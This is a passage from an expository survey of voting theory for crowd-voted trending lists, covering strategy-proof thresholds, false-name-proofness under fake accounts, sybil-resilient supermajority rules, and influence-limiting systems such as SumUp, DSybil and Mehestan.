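If a list may be of any length, a support threshold can be strategy-proof, unlike STV. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, considered voters who must choose any number of items from a larger collection. They assumed separable preferences, meaning that each voter regards every item as either good or bad, and that adding a good item always improves the list for that voter and adding a bad one always makes it worse, whatever else is on it.

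They proved that a rule that can produce any set of items is strategy-proof if and only if it works as follows. Each item has its own collection of winning coalitions, and the item gets onto the list when everyone in at least one of those coalitions supports it. A winning coalition still wins if more voters join it. If the rule also treats all voters alike, only the number of supporters can matter, so each item must have a support threshold, which can differ from item to item.

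If an item needs 400 supporters to get on the list, one user's vote matters only when exactly 399 others support the item. With 400 or more other supporters, the item is listed whatever the user does, and with 398 or fewer, it stays off. Users therefore never lose by voting honestly, which means supporting the item if they want it on the list and withholding support if they don't.

The same reasoning applies to every other item, because support for one has no effect on another. This independence is also the main reason only threshold rules are strategy-proof. If votes on the flood story could affect the football story, some reader would have a reason to vote dishonestly on the flood story to get the football result they wanted.

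The kinds of threshold that sites use differ in how well they fit the theorem:

- **A fixed number of accounts** fits it directly.
- **A share of all users** fits as long as the number of registered users stays the same.
- **Support from several groups** fits the general form, though it does not treat all voters alike. If an item needs 200 supporters in each of two groups, its winning coalitions are those with at least 200 members from each. The guarantee lapses if a site sorts users into groups by how they vote, because a user may then gain by voting falsely to change groups.
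- **A share of active voters** does not fit, because the threshold rises when more people vote. If an item's support is exactly at the threshold, one user who dislikes it and would otherwise stay silent can push it off the list by posting about anything else.

Preferences are not always separable, either. A reader may want one story about the flood on the list but not two. If the first seems certain to qualify, the reader has a reason not to vote for the second, even though they would want it on its own. Crowd-voted lists often contain such near-duplicates, which gives sites another reason to merge hashtags about the same subject, as X does.

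The theorem also doesn't help a site decide how high a threshold should be. A threshold of one supporter is as strategy-proof as a threshold of a million, even though one would let any user put anything on the list and the other would keep nearly everything off it. The height determines how many accounts an attacker needs, and a site has to choose it on grounds other than strategy-proofness.

### Why a fixed number of places spoils the guarantee

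Suppose a site lists up to two items and sets a threshold of 40 supporters for each. Users may support as many items as they like. If more than two items qualify, the site lists the two with the most supporters, and ties go to the older item. Item A has 70 supporters, and B and C have 51 each. B is older than C, so the site lists A and B.

One of the users who support all three items prefers C to B. If this user withdraws support from B, B's total falls to 50 and C takes its place on the list. All three items are well above the threshold, but the list has only two places, so supporting B also hurts C's chances.

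A site might try to avoid this by setting the threshold so high that there are never more qualifying items than places. Barberà, Massó and Neme show that a voter can still gain by lying. In their example, three voters choose between two items, x and y. Only one item can win, and it needs the support of all three voters. Each voter may name only one item, because a list of two is impossible. The first voter would like either item but prefers x, while the others want y. If the first voter honestly names x, neither item gets three votes and the list stays empty. If the first voter names y instead, y wins, which that voter prefers to an empty list.

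Their general theorem rules out every such repair. They assume that each voter gives every item a positive or negative value and judges a list by the sum of its items' values. A strategy-proof rule must divide the items into blocks that it can decide independently. In any block with more than two possible results, one voter must decide the result.

A list of ten places cannot be divided in this way, because a place given to one hashtag is unavailable to the others. If every list of ten hashtags is possible, the only strategy-proof rule lets a single user choose the whole list. This remains true if the site may leave some places empty. Barberà, Massó and Neme point out that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is the special case of their theorem in which exactly one item wins.

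A site therefore has to choose between a fixed number of places on its list and a guarantee that honest voting is best. With a threshold of 400 and no limit on length, it might list 60 topics in the evening and none at 3 a.m. Many sites would sensibly prefer ten places and accept that a few users could gain by lying, since a single user can gain this way only when two items are almost tied.

### What strategy-proofness leaves open

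The most obvious gap in strategy-proofness is that it doesn't protect against extra accounts. Wagman and Conitzer note that even a majority vote between two options, which is strategy-proof, is not false-name-proof, because a voter who can vote twice gains by doing so. With a threshold of 400, someone with 400 accounts can list any item without casting a dishonest vote.

Real people can also gain by making a deal. Suppose an item needs 50 supporters. One group of 30 users badly wants item F and slightly dislikes item G, and another group of 30 feels the opposite way. If everyone votes honestly, both items fail with 30 supporters each. If the groups agree to support each other's items, both pass with 60, and all 60 users are happier. No user could have achieved this alone, so the rule is still strategy-proof.

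The definition also assumes a fixed set of items, but anyone can add a candidate to a crowd-voted list by inventing a hashtag. Suppose 600 people are posting about a protest and the threshold is 400. If an opponent popularises a second hashtag for the same protest and half of them switch to it, each hashtag has 300 supporters and neither qualifies. STV would offer some protection if users ranked the two hashtags next to each other. Green-Armytage's simulations point to similar problems in ordinary elections. Plurality voting gave losing candidates the greatest incentive to leave a race, and the Borda count, a scoring rule with evenly spaced points, gave them the greatest incentive to enter one.

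Finally, when the site infers a user's ranking, that user casts no ballot, honest or otherwise. Chakraborty and colleagues tested their method for Twitter by asking ten volunteers to rank ten hashtags in each of 15 rounds. They compared the volunteers' rankings with the inferred ones using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The average was 0.702, which on the usual definition means that the two rankings put about 85% of pairs of hashtags in the same order.

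That figure is hard to interpret, because Chakraborty and colleagues report 0.317 for random orderings, which should average close to zero. The volunteers were also active Twitter users, but the method matters most for silent users, about whom the site has less data. And ranking ten hashtags is a much easier test than ranking the 1,000 that competed in each simulated election.

Inference also gives attackers a new target: the experts. The method infers users' interests from the experts they follow, and a hashtag's topic from the experts who post it. If a few football experts post a hashtag, it may rise in the inferred rankings of many users who follow football, even though none of them voted for it. An attacker who can influence those experts may therefore gain the inferred support of many genuine users without controlling their accounts.

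| What remains open | Why strategy-proofness does not cover it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extra accounts | Each voter has one ballot | 400 accounts meet a threshold of 400 by voting honestly |
| Coalitions | Only one voter changes their ballot | Two groups of 30 trade votes, and both their items reach 50 |
| Control of which items compete | The set of items is fixed | A second hashtag splits 600 supporters into two groups of 300 |
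| Errors in inferred rankings | Voters report their own preferences | A few experts' posts raise a hashtag in the rankings of silent users |

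## Proofs about fake accounts: what survives when one person can vote many times

A voting rule is false-name-proof if no voter can gain by casting extra votes through other accounts. Like strategy-proofness, this must hold in every election, so a single counterexample disqualifies a rule. STV fails because, in the count with 100 voters, any one of item 5's 22 supporters could have put it on the list by opening 18 accounts. A majority vote between two options also fails, although it is strategy-proof.

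The same is true of the median, which suits choices along a line where each voter prefers options closer to their favourite. Suppose five users vote on how many places a list should have, answering 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the site takes the middle answer, 6. The user who wants ten places gains nothing by answering 50, because the middle answer would still be 6. But if this user opens four more accounts and answers 10 from each, five of the nine answers are 10, so the median becomes 10.

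*False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*, by Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo, identifies the rules for such choices that resist extra votes, treat voters alike and never pass over a result that would please some voters and hurt none. *False-Name-Proof Facility Location* (2019) calls them target rules. The site fixes a target in advance, say five places. If every voter wants more than five, the smallest answer wins, and if every voter wants fewer, the largest does. If voters disagree about the direction, the list keeps five places. Extra accounts gain a voter nothing under these rules, but most genuine votes have no effect either. If a million users want 20 places and one wants four, the list stays at five.

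### Unanimity or chance

A target rule favours one option over the others. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, asked what is possible if a rule must treat all options alike. The paper considers rules that choose a single winner, treat all voters alike and may use chance. The rules must also be false-name-proof and satisfy participation, which means that no voter ever does better by staying away.

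Conitzer proved that every such rule has the same form. With some fixed probability, it picks an option at random, ignoring the votes. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If all voters prefer the same one, that option wins, and if not, a fair coin flip decides.

Suppose a voting rule for two options, A and B, must never give anyone a reason to vote twice or stay away, and each option already has at least one vote. Another vote for A can't raise A's chance of winning, because an existing supporter would then gain by casting it from a second account. It can't lower A's chance either, because a genuine newcomer who preferred A would then do better by not voting. A's chance is therefore the same with one vote as with a thousand, and the same holds for B. If the rule also treats the options equally, it must decide a 1,000 to 1 result with a fair coin flip, just as it would a 1 to 1 tie.

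The more options there are, the less likely even a unanimous favorite is to win. Suppose 3,000 hashtags compete for one place and every user ranks the same one first. Even if the rule never ignores the votes, that hashtag wins only if it is one of the two drawn, which is a 1 in 1,500 chance.

### Why only the extreme thresholds pass

Conitzer's result doesn't apply to support thresholds because they treat listing an item differently from leaving it off. Thresholds are also strategy-proof when the list can be any length, but few of them resist fake accounts. Fioravanti and Jordi Massó published a theorem showing this in 2024, and Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) describe it in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*.

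The theorem covers rules that can produce any set of items. It assumes voters have separable preferences, meaning they regard each item as good or bad whatever else is on the list. If such a rule is both strategy-proof and false-name-proof, each item must require either a single vote or the support of everyone who votes. Different items may have different thresholds, but an item can't switch between the two as the number of voters changes.

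To see why everything in between fails, suppose 100 people vote and an item needs 40 supporters. If it has 39, one of them can open a second account and get it listed. The site could prevent this by raising the threshold to 41 when there are 101 voters. But then an opponent of an item with exactly 40 supporters can open a second account, vote for something else and push the item off. The site can't stop both people, because the threshold would have to both rise and stay at 40 when the 101st account appears.

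The two extreme thresholds avoid this conflict. If one vote is enough, an item that falls short has no supporters who could cheat for it. Requiring everyone to agree also works, because an item that qualifies then has no opponents who could cheat against it.

Under the theorem, a rule fails if anyone can gain by adding fake accounts, however many it takes. At night, the invented site's 2% rule requires 400 supporters out of 20,000 active users. An item with 395 supporters needs six fake accounts to get onto the list, while opponents need 251 to remove an item with 405. A threshold fixed at 400 also fails, even though opponents can't use extra accounts to remove anything.

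The two rules that pass are not much use to a website either, since a single account can list anything under one and block anything under the other. Fake accounts are pointless under these rules because one genuine account already has as much power as a thousand.

With a threshold of 400, by contrast, a spammer needs 100 accounts even for an item that already has 300 genuine supporters. Yet this rule fails the test of false-name-proofness, just as a rule that a single extra account can always overturn does. To compare thresholds, a site has to ask how many accounts an attack takes and what they cost.

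### Ignoring identical votes

Bonifacio and Fioravanti studied a milder form of cheating, in which a voter can only repeat the same ballot. They required that repeating a ballot never help the voter, and they also required participation, which means that no one does better by not voting. If voters are never indifferent between two outcomes, these two conditions together mean that repeated ballots can't change the result. A copy can't improve the result for the person who cast the ballot, or they would cast it from a second account. It can't make the result worse for them either, because the copy might come from another person with the same views, who would then do better by not voting.

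Such a rule can take account of which different ballots people cast, but not of how many people cast each one. It must therefore treat all voters alike, and if it never uses chance, it can't treat all options alike. With two options, a vote of 1,000 to 1 is equivalent to a vote of 1 to 1, so a rule that never uses chance must favour one of the options. Conitzer had already shown that no such rule can treat all options alike without using chance if voters can cast several different ballots. The new result shows that this is true even if voters can only cast exact copies of one ballot.

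More rules can resist fake accounts when the list can be any length. One rule described by Bonifacio and Fioravanti lists an item if it appears on more than half of the *different* ballots. Suppose 1,000 users support both the flood story and the strike story, 600 support only the flood and one supports only football. Two of the three different ballots include the flood, so only the flood is listed. The football fan could cast the same ballot a million times without changing the result.

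However, the fan needs only two extra accounts if one votes for football and the strike and the other votes for football and the election. Of the five different ballots, three now include football and two include the flood, so football replaces the flood, against the wishes of 1,600 people. The rule therefore stops only attackers who don't vary their votes. It also isn't strategy-proof, because a voter whose honest ballot duplicates someone else's can sometimes gain by adding an item they don't want.

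Bonifacio and Fioravanti also show that, without separable preferences, no rule can satisfy their two conditions if it must also be able to produce every list, treat all items alike and consider only each voter's favourite list. With separable preferences, several rules satisfy all five requirements. But if even one voter may have a preference that isn't separable, such as wanting one story about the flood but not two, at least one of those rules will sometimes leave that voter worse off for having voted.

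### When extra votes cost something

All these results assume that extra accounts are free. Wagman and Conitzer instead studied votes between two options where each voter's first vote is free and every further one has a cost. They express this cost as a fraction of what the voter gains if their favourite wins, so a cost of 0.15 means 15% of that gain.

At that cost, under the best false-name-proof rule, an option that gets every vote wins. If both options have votes, a tie gives each a 50% chance, and each vote of lead adds 15 percentage points to the leader's chance, from 65% with a one-vote lead to 95% with a three-vote lead. An option that leads by four votes is certain to win.

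An extra vote raises the cheat's expected gain by at most 0.15, which is what it costs, so nobody profits from buying one. No rule that treats the options alike can follow the majority more closely, because a tie must give each option a one-half chance, and somebody would buy any further vote that added more than 0.15.

As the number of voters grows, the probability that this rule chooses the majority's favourite tends to 1. At a cost of c, the outcome depends on chance only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2c). That threshold stays the same however many people vote, while typical leads grow with the electorate. In the earlier example of a million voters who each toss a coin, the lead falls below four in about one election in 400.

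How large the electorate must be depends heavily on the cost of an extra vote. If that cost is a ten-thousandth of what winning is worth, chance affects the result whenever the lead is below 5,000. The typical lead of 1,000 among those million voters then gives the majority's favourite only a 60% chance of winning. An option that 51% of them favour is still certain to win.

The site also has to base its rule on the lowest cost that any voter faces, relative to what that voter stands to gain. A company that would profit greatly from a place on the list, or that already owns many accounts, may face a far lower cost relative to its gain than an ordinary user does. If the rule is based on the ordinary user's cost, the company can still gain by cheating.

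Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule for three options, assuming that voters care only whether their first choice wins. For four or more options, which includes a trending list with thousands, they give an upper limit on how often a rule can choose the most popular option and a method for computing good rules in particular cases, but no general formula.

### When a group shares the cost

The rule for individual cheats fails when they cooperate. Suppose the vote is tied at two each and an extra vote costs 0.15. If A's two supporters each add a vote, A leads four to two and its chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%. Each supporter gains 0.30 at a cost of 0.15. Neither could have profited by adding a vote alone, but each also benefits from the other's extra vote.

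To prevent this, the rule has to make each extra vote worth less as an option gains supporters, because ten people can share the cost of an extra vote. A vote that could add 0.15 before can now add only 0.15 divided by the number of votes the option already has.

| Votes | Leader's chance if only individuals cheat | Leader's chance if groups may share the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 65% | 65% |
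| 3 to 1 | 80% | 72.5% |
| 5 to 1 | 100% | 81.3% |
| 4 to 2 | 80% | 62.5% |
| 5 to 4 | 65% | 53.8% |
| 200 to 100 | 100% | 60.4% |

Adding more voters no longer solves the problem. In a large election, the leading option's chance of winning is close to one half plus c times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its votes to its rival's. At a cost c of 0.1, an option with twice as many votes as its rival wins about 57% of the time, whether 300 people vote or 300 million. It would need about 148 times as many votes to be certain of winning.

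Wagman and Conitzer prove a general version of this. Suppose each voter independently prefers A with a fixed probability between one third and two thirds. As the electorate grows without limit, the best rule that resists groups chooses the minority's option at least 40% of the time at a cost of 0.1, and at least 49% of the time at a cost of 0.01.

This result assumes that group members can trust one another to carry out the plan and share the cost equally. That may be too pessimistic for strangers, but it is more realistic for organised campaigns such as those Jakesch and colleagues observed in India.

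Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer (2012), in *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections*, accept that some people will vote several times and ask when the result can still be believed. In their model, each voter independently has a random number of accounts, and the site can influence that number, for example by making people solve puzzles that are hard for software. After the vote, a statistical test helps the site judge whether the apparent winner is the real one. Because the model treats voters as independent, it suits scattered cheating better than a coordinated campaign.

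### Requiring a supermajority

Another approach is to assume that fake accounts make up no more than a known share of the electorate, and to stop them from overruling genuine voters. It relies on Shapiro and Talmon's argument in *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2019) that voters should always be able to keep things as they are. If a city asks where to move its hospital, for instance, leaving it in place should be one of the options. For an item on a crowd-voted list, the obvious status quo is that it isn't listed.

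Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, default to the status quo when the votes leave doubt. Conitzer's theorem doesn't apply because their rule doesn't treat all options alike. Their aim is also more modest, since people may still gain by opening fake accounts. They want safety, which means the fakes can't force a change that most genuine voters don't support, and liveness, which means genuine voters can still bring about a change when all the fakes oppose it.

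Suppose 1,000 accounts vote on a proposal and 100 of them are fake. A majority of the 900 genuine voters is more than 450. In the worst case, all 100 fakes support the proposal, so it could get 550 votes with only 450 genuine supporters. The site should therefore require more than 550 votes, a threshold of 55%, to ensure that any proposal that passes has a genuine majority behind it. In general, the lowest safe threshold is one half plus half the share of fakes.

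Liveness depends on what happens when the fakes vote the other way. The proposal then needs more than 550 votes from the 900 genuine voters, or just over 61% of them. As the share of fakes grows, this becomes harder:

| Fake share of all votes | Votes required | Genuine support required if all fakes oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | More than 50% | More than 50% |
| 10% | More than 55% | More than 61.1% |
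| 20% | More than 60% | More than 75% |
| 30% | More than 65% | More than 92.9% |
| One third | More than 66.7% | More than 100%, which is impossible |

If a third of the votes are fake, a safe rule requires more than two thirds of all votes, but genuine voters have only two thirds, so the fake votes can block everything. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues later proved that no other rule can be both safe and live with that share of fake votes.

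Shahaf and colleagues suggest estimating how many of a site's accounts are fake by inspecting a random sample and adding a margin for error. This works only if inspectors can recognise fake accounts and the sample is drawn from the accounts that vote in the round in question. On the invented site with a million users, 500 fake accounts are 0.05% of the total, but if they all join the 20,000 genuine users who post at 3 a.m., they make up 2.4% of the voters.

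Few trending topics have the support of half the voters, so a list needs a lower threshold, which fake accounts raise by a larger proportion. Suppose a site wants every listed item to have the support of at least 2% of the genuine voters, and 1,000 of its 20,000 active accounts are fake. Two per cent of the 19,000 genuine voters is 380, but all 1,000 fakes might support the same item, so the threshold has to be 1,380, or 6.9% of all active accounts. This is more than triple the original threshold, whereas the same share of fakes would raise the requirement for a majority decision only from 50% to 52.5%. The higher threshold also excludes any honest item with between 380 and 1,379 supporters.

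### When most people don't vote

Shahaf and colleagues assume that every genuine user votes. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. If 350 of the 900 genuine users in the example stay silent, a rule that is safe in the worst case must assume that all 350 oppose the proposal. The proposal still needs more than 450 genuine supporters, and so more than 550 votes in total. But only 550 genuine users vote, so even if they all agree, they can't pass anything the fakes oppose.

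Meir and colleagues prove that a rule can be both safe and live only if three times the share of fakes plus twice the share of silent genuine users is less than 1, with both measured as shares of all accounts. They give 10% fakes and 35% silent users as a case that works, but 3 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.35 is exactly 1, so it fails their condition. With no fakes, the condition fails once half of the users are silent.

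They get a better limit by assuming that silent users hold the same mix of opinions as the genuine users who vote. In the example, a majority of all genuine users then corresponds to more than 275 of the 550 who vote. Adding the 100 fakes raises the requirement to more than 375 of the 650 votes cast, about 58%, which the genuine voters can easily meet. The condition now counts silent users once instead of twice, and is equivalent to requiring that fakes cast less than a third of the votes.

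Nearly all users in the Twitter data of Chakraborty and colleagues were silent, so only the second condition could hold. With about 7,800 active users in a round, 3,900 fake accounts would be enough to break it, though the true figure is probably higher because the data were a sample of posts. People who post about a topic are also hardly a random sample of those who don't.

Competition between items creates a further problem. One way to protect the status quo is to give it extra votes and then choose whichever option has the most. Suppose 40 genuine voters support item A, 35 support item B, and 25 fakes also vote for B. B then has 60 votes and beats A, the genuine voters' favourite. The site can stop B by giving the status quo 60 extra votes. But then, even if all 75 genuine voters voted for the same item, the 25 fakes could defeat it by voting for the status quo, which would have 85 votes.

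A supermajority avoids this, because a fake share of 25% requires 62.5% support and B has only 60%. The guarantees also hold if the site decides many yes-or-no questions at once, as it does when a list can be any length. They don't extend to a list with exactly ten places, where listing one item means leaving out another.

Meir and colleagues also consider letting silent users delegate their votes. When the options lie along a line, such as the number of places on a list, each silent user's vote goes to the active voter with the closest opinion. If the active genuine voters are a random sample, the limit returns to one third of all accounts, however small the fraction of users who vote, although the result is only approximate when there are few active voters. An attacker would then need half as many fake accounts as there are genuine users, including the silent ones.

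Meir and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unrealistic to assume every silent user's vote goes to the right person. Chakraborty and colleagues also supply votes for silent users, by inferring their rankings, and their method depends just as much on getting those votes right.

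## Algorithms that cap the influence of each account

A site can limit how far any account, or any cluster of accounts, can move the result, rather than counting accounts against a threshold. Limiting each account does little on its own, because an attacker can open more accounts. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) proves this for online organisations whose members vote with tokens. Quadratic voting is meant to stop rich members from dominating by making a member's voting power the square root of their tokens, so someone with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes. But if opening an account and voting from it costs one token, the same person can put two tokens into each of 5,000 accounts, have one left in each after the cost, and get 5,000 votes.

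A useful cap therefore has to depend on something harder to multiply than accounts, such as links to genuine users or a record of useful votes.

### SumUp: votes that travel along links

*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) introduces SumUp, a system that counts a vote only if it can reach a trusted person, the vote collector, through a chain of links between users. Both users must consent to a link, so fake accounts can link freely to each other but need a genuine user's cooperation to link to anyone else.

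Each vote uses up one unit of capacity on every link it crosses. If every link had a capacity of one, an attacker with 20 links to genuine users could get at most 20 votes through, however many accounts stood behind those links. But a collector with ten links could receive only ten votes in total, so SumUp widens the links near the collector:

1. The collector starts with 100 tickets and divides them evenly among their own links.
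2. Each person who receives tickets keeps one and divides the rest among the links that lead further out.
3. A link's capacity is one plus the number of tickets that passed along it. Beyond the point where the tickets run out, every link has a capacity of one.
4. If more votes arrive than half the number of tickets, SumUp doubles the tickets and starts again.

Suppose a site with a million users lists any item that gets 400 votes. A spammer has 1,000 accounts, but these have only 20 links to genuine users. No genuine user votes for the spammer's item, while another item has 420 genuine supporters.

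| Item | Votes cast | Plain count | SumUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer's item | 1,000 | 1,000 (listed) | About 20 (not listed) |
| Genuine item | 420 | 420 (listed) | About 378 (not listed) |

Opening another 10,000 accounts would not gain the spammer any votes. If the 20 links are in random places, the chance that any of them is close enough to the collector to carry extra votes is at most 0.2%. The genuine item misses the threshold because the example assumes that SumUp collects only 90% of genuine votes. To keep listing such items, the site would have to lower the threshold to about 360, and the spammer would then need about 360 links.

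Tran and colleagues found results close to these assumptions when they simulated attacks on the YouTube and Flickr networks and on an artificial network. Each link to the attacker carried about one fake vote on average, even when a tenth of the genuine users voted. SumUp collected more than 90% of genuine votes when less than 1% of users voted.

An attacker who gets close to the collector can do far more damage. In another simulation, one of the collector's four links led to the attacker, who cast 800 votes against 400 genuine ones. The collector can respond by marking votes as malicious, which reduces the capacity of the links they came through and eventually removes those links. After one round, the attacker had 97 votes, and after about 22 rounds it had none. This works only if the collector can recognise malicious votes.

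### What SumUp found on Digg

Digg was a news site where users voted for stories and the most popular reached the front page. Tran and colleagues ran nearly four years of its votes through SumUp, with Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, as the collector. They expected SumUp to collect at least 90% of the votes for a normal story. It collected less than half of the votes for about 800 of the 137,480 stories that had reached the front page.

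They inspected a random 30 of these and found suspicious signs in 15. In ten, more than 30% of the voters had registered on the day the story appeared, four had fewer than 50 votes in total, and one was an advertisement. Stories with a low share of collected votes also attracted more negative votes after reaching the front page.

This is only moderate evidence of fake accounts, because a story that spreads outside Digg can bring in new users who register to vote for it. Most of the low counts came from voters having few links to the rest of the network, as both newcomers and fake accounts do. Only five of the suspicious stories showed a clearer pattern, in which one voter had links to about 30 accounts with similar names and the same registration date.

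New users lose the most under SumUp, because a vote from an account that nobody has linked to can't reach the collector. Most accounts outside the well-connected part of Digg's network had no followers, and about 12% of Digg's votes came from outside that part.

Mohaisen and Kim (2013) note in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* that all defences that use social networks assume that genuine users are well connected to one another and that attackers find it hard to get links to genuine users. A genuine community with few outside links, such as speakers of a minority language, breaks the first assumption and can look like a cluster of fakes. A patient attacker can undermine the second by behaving like an ordinary user and making friends. On Digg, a link meant only that one user wanted to see the stories another submitted, so an account could earn links by submitting good stories.

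The impossibility results for extra votes also apply to SumUp. A genuine user with three links can open two more accounts and may get three votes counted instead of one.

### DSybil: trust for useful votes

Yu, Shi and colleagues argue in *DSybil* that even one fake vote per link is too many. They estimate that only 0.1% to 1% of a site's genuine users vote on a typical item, so an attacker only has to outnumber those few voters. A botnet, a network of infected computers under one person's control, can easily contain 100,000 machines. Even if the site limited the attacker to one account per machine, it would need 10 million to 100 million genuine users to match the botnet's votes.

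An attacker can also infect real users' computers and exploit the links those users already have. On a site where a million users have ten links each, an attacker who takes over 1,000 users gets about 10,000 links. SumUp would then let through about 10,000 fake votes, equal to one vote each from 1% of the site's users.

DSybil judges accounts by their past votes and ignores links. It makes recommendations for one reader, whom Yu and colleagues call Alice, and assumes that Alice finds each story either good or bad. Every account starts with no trust. If the combined trust of a story's voters reaches a threshold, say 1, DSybil recommends that story. If no story reaches the threshold, it recommends one at random.

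DSybil then adjusts the voters' trust according to Alice's verdict. If the story is bad, everyone who voted for it loses half their trust. If the story was a random pick and is good, DSybil divides half a unit of trust among the voters who had none, then doubles the trust of all the story's voters. If a story that had already reached the threshold is good, nobody gains trust, because its voters already had enough to get it recommended. This stops fake accounts from earning trust by voting for good stories that trusted users have already found.

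Suppose 1,000 fake accounts and 250 genuine ones, all starting with no trust, vote for a random pick that Alice likes. Each account ends up with 0.0008 trust, so the fake accounts hold 0.8 in total, too little to force a story on Alice. If they help her find another good story in the same way, their total doubles to 1.6. They can now push a bad story, but doing so halves their trust to 0.8.

### How many bad recommendations get through

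Yu and colleagues prove that the expected number of bad stories Alice reads is at most proportional to D × log M. M is the largest number of fake accounts that vote for any one story. D is the smallest number of genuine users with Alice's taste who together have voted for a large share of the good stories, such as 60%. Yu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

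Because of the logarithm, the limit on bad recommendations rises slowly as the number of fake accounts grows. Suppose half of all stories are good, D is five and no story gets more than 30,720 genuine votes. The full formula then allows about 570 bad recommendations in total if up to 1,000 fake accounts vote for each story, and 1,200 if up to 10 billion do.

Adding genuine users also makes little difference. Having users who stay for a long time and vote often helps much more, because fewer people are then needed to cover the good stories. Under STV, by contrast, the number of accounts needed to guarantee a place grows in proportion to the electorate.

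To estimate D, Yu and colleagues used a year of Digg records, with 44.7 million votes by about 497,000 users. The records don't show which users share Alice's taste, so they chose 1% of users at random to stand in for them. Together, fewer than five of these users had voted for 60% of the stories, because a few people voted extremely often. If everyone had voted equally often, it would have taken at least 240 users to cover the same share.

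The DSybil paper calculates the worst case for a reader who chooses 20 stories a day from 100 good and 100 bad ones. With 10 billion fake voters on a story, about 12% of the recommendations would be bad. This would fall to 6% if the reader had used DSybil for a day before the attack began, and to 4% after a month. These percentages come from a formula rather than from real attacks, and they assume that like-minded users are chosen at random. Real tastes cluster, so a reader with unusual interests might not share them with any frequent voter.

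DSybil's recommendations also differ from reader to reader. To produce a single crowd-voted list, a site would have to appoint a person or panel to take Alice's role, and voters who disagreed with that person or panel would lose influence.

New voters have no influence until Alice likes a randomly recommended item that they voted for. DSybil makes fewer random recommendations as it identifies trustworthy voters, so an occasional voter may never gain influence.

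A patient attacker can earn trust by voting for good stories, and the bound already allows for this. Yu and colleagues note that a trial period wouldn't help, because an account could cast ten good votes and then start cheating. But the bound limits only the number of bad recommendations, not the harm each one does, so an attacker could save up trust to spread one false story on the eve of an election.

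### Why resistance costs honest information

Systems that make accounts earn their influence discard some useful information from accounts that haven't earned it yet. Resnick and Sami calculate how much in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*. Their algorithm, the Influence Limiter, predicts how a user, or a group that receives identical recommendations, will rate an item. Once the real rating arrives, the algorithm checks whether each earlier rater moved the prediction closer to that rating or further away. Raters who improve predictions gain influence. The harm a rater does can never exceed the good they have done by more than a small allowance. To keep the total damage from n fake accounts below c, the site sets each account's allowance at c/n.

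Genuine newcomers get the same tiny amount of influence. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each genuine rater is at most proportional to log(n/c), and that any algorithm with the same protection must lose about that much in the worst case. This is because a well-informed newcomer looks much like a random guesser until both have rated many items, so a site can't limit one without limiting the other. If c is 1, raising n from a thousand fake accounts to a million doubles the loss. Protecting against an unlimited number would require discarding all the information that genuine raters provide.

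DSybil can cope with an unlimited number of fake accounts over time, but only if no more than M of them vote on any one story. To enforce this limit, Yu and colleagues suggest that once votes on a story pass a very high number, such as a billion, each account should have to solve a puzzle every week that takes a computer one minute. They estimate that an attacker would then need about a million infected computers to cast 10 billion votes on a story.

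Another weakness of the Influence Limiter is that it measures only a rating's immediate effect. An attacker can do further damage if the rating also distorts later predictions. Resnick and Sami consider this a particular danger in recommender systems, because attackers can often work out how a well-known algorithm will respond.

### Robust Sparse Voting: a fixed limit for every account

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) describes Mehestan, a system that limits each account's influence regardless of its record. It is meant for sites where each user scores only a few items. Removing all of one voter's scores can't change any item's overall score by more than a set amount, L, so a thousand accounts can change it by at most 1,000 × L.

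Ordinary averages and medians offer no such guarantee. If only one person has scored a video, that person's score is both the average and the median. Mehestan uses a modified median that starts at zero. Every voter pulls it towards their own score with equal force, while an opposing force pulls it back towards zero, more strongly the further it moves. The modified median is the value z that minimises z²/(2L) plus the sum of the distances between z and the voters' scores.

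Suppose 100 genuine users give a video a score of −1 and 1,000 fake accounts give it 10:

| Method | Score without the fakes | Score with the fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −1 | 9 |
| Median | −1 | 10 |
| Modified median, L = 0.001 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The fakes raise the modified median by exactly 1,000 × L, or one point. That is far less than they could raise the average, but still enough to turn a negative score positive. The genuine users lose influence too. Even without an attack, their unanimous −1 becomes a score of −0.1, and it would take 1,000 of them to bring it to −1. New items with few voters therefore stay close to zero, whether they are good or bad.

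Mehestan also has to correct for some users scoring generously and others harshly. It first rescales each user's scores to run from 0 to 1. It then compares pairs of users on the items both have scored and adjusts everyone's scores to a common scale. Because fake accounts could distort these comparisons, Mehestan limits each account's effect on them as well. Finally, it combines the adjusted scores using the modified median.

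A smaller L gives more protection but requires more voters. Allouah and colleagues prove that if voters agree about the items and differ only in how they use the scale, Mehestan recovers their shared opinion, provided enough people have scored each item and every two voters have enough scores in common to compare. A sufficient number of voters per item is 8r²/L, where r is the largest difference between two items' true scores divided by the smallest. If L is 0.1 and r is 10, that is 8,000 voters per item, and halving L doubles the number.

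In simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, setting L at 0.1 reduced accuracy slightly when everyone was honest and improved it when malicious voters took part. But the malicious voters all submitted the same random scores, which is a much cruder attack than targeting one item.

### How Tournesol limits the accounts

Mehestan limits each account's influence however voters behave, but a site still needs to control how many accounts an attacker can use. Tournesol, which recommends videos using its contributors' judgements, addresses this by giving accounts different weights. Its scoring software, Solidago, initially classes accounts as trusted if their email addresses are at domains where one person can't easily get many addresses. Trusted users can then vouch for others.

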